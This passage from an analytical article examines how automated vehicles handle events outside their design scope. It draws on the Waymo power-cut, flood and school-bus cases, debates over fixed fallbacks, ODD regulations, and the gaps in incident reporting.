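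The trouble had a shared cause, as with the frozen sensors on the A321. A city-wide power cut can make hundreds of cars need help at once, even if such requests are normally rare.

Stopped robotaxis can also block other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites images of this. According to the commentary, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

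Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Its longer-term remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the queue of confirmation requests and the risk of blocked streets, but it also raises the risk of wrong decisions at junctions, because cars will request confirmation less often and lose some checks that would have caught a mistake. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this trade-off is worthwhile without figures on how often confirmation changed a car's decision.

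### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected potentially untraversable water and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's recall filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). FOX 4's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the flood swept the car away, but dates the event to 21 April. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on 20 April, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*.

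The car had already detected the water and flagged that it might be too deep, so a better novelty detector would not have helped. The weakness was in the response. According to the filing, the cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. Slowing down reduces the harm from many hazards, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. The filing gives no reason for this design, though one possibility is that stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind.

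The recall covered up to 3,791 of Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. This figure includes all vehicles with the same software, whether or not they had driven into water. Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service, which Electrek (2026) expected to resume in May after a review of flood monitoring.

Electrek describes the remedy as an over-the-air software update. According to the filing, on the day of the event Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. In Hodge and colleagues' terms, it made the ODD smaller and left for later how the cars behave when they reach floodwater. On 11 May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report.

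Restricting the ODD was a reasonable first step, since it took effect within hours. But it relies on knowing in advance which roads may flood and when. If a water main burst on a dry day, there would be no warning, and the car would again have to respond to what its sensors detected.

### Stopped school buses

A stopped school bus is a foreseeable event. American law requires drivers to wait while a bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and in 2018 a stopped school bus was already an example of what Uber's operators could note on their tablets. School buses differ from the flood and the power cut because a novelty detector may not help at all. If the training data contain plenty of school buses, a stopped one should get a low anomaly score, and the detector will raise no alarm when the car passes it.

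NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software problem that could make its cars slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going. A car that stops has probably recognised something that requires a stop, so the error may lie in the decision to drive on. NHTSA has not published a finding on the cause.

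Waymo said it had updated its cars by 17 November 2025 and that they now did better than human drivers around stopped school buses. A week later, Topka (2025) of NHTSA cited 19 documented incidents in Austin, Texas, in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, and asked whether the company would suspend driving when pupils were travelling, as the school district had requested. The district also reported that five incidents in November happened after Waymo announced the update. In December, Waymo filed a recall, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), covering 3,067 vehicles with software from before 5 November.

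In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, in at least one of the later incidents, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus but drove on after a human remote agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

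If Waymo's completion date is right, the later incidents show that the fix was incomplete, but not that it achieved nothing. For example, if there were 10 incidents in the three months before a fix and 20 in the year after it, two thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved. NHTSA's real numbers would settle this, but the public filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's figure is also hard to interpret, because citations depend on whether police act on a video, and the months since March include a summer holiday in which few school buses ran.

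For foreseeable events like this one, testing the specific rule repeatedly is more useful than a general detector. Engineers can stage a stopped bus with different lighting, traffic and waiting times, and check that the car stays put until the arm folds away. They can also compare failures per thousand encounters before and after an update.

### Whether a fixed fallback is enough

Stopping or staying stopped would probably have been good enough in Tempe, San Antonio and the school-bus incidents, but in San Francisco stopping was the problem. These cases are mixed evidence in a dispute about how a machine should respond once it detects trouble.

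Wray and colleagues argue against relying on a fixed fallback. They list eight requirements for a machine that meets situations outside its design scope:

1. It should usually avoid catastrophic outcomes, since it may not get a second try.
2. It should cope with actions and changes that it cannot reverse.
3. It should manage long tasks with several goals, some of which may conflict.
4. It should make up for sensors that show only part of the situation.
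5. It should learn new strategies and change old ones.
6. It should react fast when it has to and think longer when it can.
7. It should keep pursuing its task the first time it meets the situation.
8. It should improve after only a few such encounters.

Their example of a fixed fallback is a drone that returns to base whenever something unfamiliar happens. The drone abandons its task, which fails the seventh requirement, and it will do the same next time, which fails the eighth. More seriously, the fallback works only if the designers correctly guessed which situations should trigger it and what the drone should then do. The San Francisco power cut supports this last objection. Waymo's confirmation procedure relied on an assumption about scale made during its early deployment, and the power cut exceeded that scale.

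Wray and colleagues prefer a machine that quickly rates a situation by general qualities, such as how urgent and familiar it is and how much control the machine has, to help it decide whether to plan or act immediately. They take the idea from psychological theories of human emotion and have not built it. They concede that an existing approach, in which a robot tries to replan and uses a default action if time runs out, nearly meets their requirements. They object that designers set the time limit in advance, so it may not suit the situation.

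The main argument for a simple fallback is that engineers can check it. A car at speed *v* that reacts after a time *t* and brakes at *a* stops within

*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*.

A car travelling at 45 mph, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 39 metres. On a slippery road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 61 metres. The lidar on Uber's car had a range of over 100 metres, so a car that braked promptly could have stopped for any stationary object detected near the limit of that range. Engineers can confirm such figures with a few days of track tests, but they cannot do the same for a machine that invents a new response to each situation, because the number of possible situations and responses grows as Haug and colleagues calculated.

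The seventh and eighth requirements also seem too strict for many machines. A delivery robot can abandon a parcel with little loss to its owner. Improvements also don't have to happen inside the machine, since Waymo's staff changed the whole fleet's operating limits within hours of one flood. Wray and colleagues' requirements make more sense for a spacecraft or an undersea robot, where abandoning the task may mean losing the mission and nobody can intervene quickly.

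On balance, the four cases support giving cars a few simple fallbacks and a better rule for choosing between them. A car might cross slowly, pull over or stop in its lane, depending on which is safest there. Engineers should also test the fallback for the whole fleet by having every car request help at once, because a test with one car would have missed the San Francisco problem.

### Principles for designing the response

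Marron and colleagues propose design principles that fall between these positions. They want general rules that each machine carries out in its own way. "Slow down" might mean a lower speed for a car on a motorway and an immediate stop for a factory vehicle. They also distinguish a machine's goals from its responsibilities. A taxi that cannot reach the destination has failed at its goal, but it is still responsible for finding the passenger another way to travel.

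Several other principles bear directly on the four cases:

- **General knowledge.** The machine should know how things normally move, for example that boxes stay put and people do not. Uber's software assumed that an unknown object was stationary even after its position had changed.
- **Information from outside.** The machine should use weather forecasts and similar reports while it runs. Waymo's remedies for the flood and the power cut both do this.
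- **Reflection.** The machine should notice when it has been in the same state before, or when an action has not had the expected result. A car that has waited several minutes for a reply could then try something else.
- **Help from others.** Designers should settle whom the machine will contact, what skills that person needs and what information to send. It should also accept help that it did not request, for instance from a passer-by who knows of a danger ahead.
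- **Imitation.** If every other car is queuing in the next lane, the empty lane is probably blocked, and the machine should join the queue.

The San Francisco case raises a question missing from their list about help, which is how many machines may ask at once. The school bus cases show a danger in imitating other drivers. Education Week (2026) reports that some security videos show human drivers passing stopped buses alongside the automated cars, so a car that copied the surrounding traffic could have broken the law too. It is safer for a car to treat what other drivers do as evidence than to copy it. A queue or a line of cars turning round is a sign that something may be wrong, and the car can then slow down and check.

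Marron and colleagues also suggest ways for developers to anticipate more events. Developers can imagine the machine in a harder setting, such as a suburban car in a crowded medieval alley, and ask which of the problems there could also occur in the suburb. They can study famous failures of similar systems, or challenge colleagues to make the machine fail. Nobody has measured how much these exercises help, but they take few resources, and any of them might have led developers to consider a person crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

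### Rules for leaving the ODD

Vehicle rules mostly address the narrower question of what a system must do when it reaches the edge of its ODD or can no longer drive. The goal is usually called a minimal risk condition, a reasonably safe state such as a complete stop.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels 0 to 5 in J3016, a standard that is not itself a law. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, which covers driverless taxis, the system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

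UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping on motorways, is binding in countries that apply it. When the edge of the ODD is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must prompt the driver to take over early enough that the car can still stop before reaching it. If the car leaves its ODD unexpectedly, the system must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin to stop itself after ten seconds, normally with gentle braking. Ten seconds is too long to wait in an emergency (the whole Tempe sequence was shorter), so the regulation has separate requirements for emergency braking.

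The United States has relied more on voluntary guidance. According to the NTSB, federal guidance from 2017 listed fallback among 12 safety elements, but developers did not have to follow it. An Arizona order of March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to state that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. The state had no process for checking these statements, and Uber did not have to make one because its car carried an operator. These details are from 2019 or earlier. In the Waymo cases, the regulator also uses recalls to deal with unsafe behaviour after it occurs.

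All such rules depend on the system detecting that it has left its ODD. A map boundary is easy to detect. Uber's software prevented operators from switching it on outside the mapped route, but operators remained responsible for conditions such as heavy rain. The depth of water on a road is harder to measure, and the San Antonio car had to estimate it from a distance. A rule that requires a safe stop outside the ODD does not help if the software classifies the flood as a wet road.

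### What incident reports leave out

Published incident reports are good evidence of how a particular failure happened, especially when investigators have the vehicle's recorded data, but poor evidence of how often vehicles fail. Suppose two fleets each have five published incidents with unexpected obstacles. If one fleet met ten such obstacles and the other met 10,000, their failure rates would be 50 percent and 0.05 percent. Companies have little reason to report the obstacles their cars handled well, and regulators seldom have reason to investigate them.

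Waymo reported that its cars handled 7,000 dark traffic signals, and companies rarely publish such counts of successes. Waymo did not say how many cars got stuck, how long they waited or how many crossings needed a person's confirmation. The figure shows that the cars usually coped, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

The number of published incidents also depends on who checks for them. School districts found many of the bus incidents because their buses carry cameras. Education Week reports that the Los Angeles district had no documented incidents, which could mean that Waymo's cars drove better there or that fewer people checked the recordings.

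False alarms are even less visible. If a car brakes for a plastic bag and nobody hits it from behind, there is usually no report. Uber added its one-second delay to prevent such events, but the NTSB's account does not include how many the delay prevented. Engineers therefore cannot weigh the harm it may have done in the Tempe crash against the unnecessary braking it avoided on other trips.
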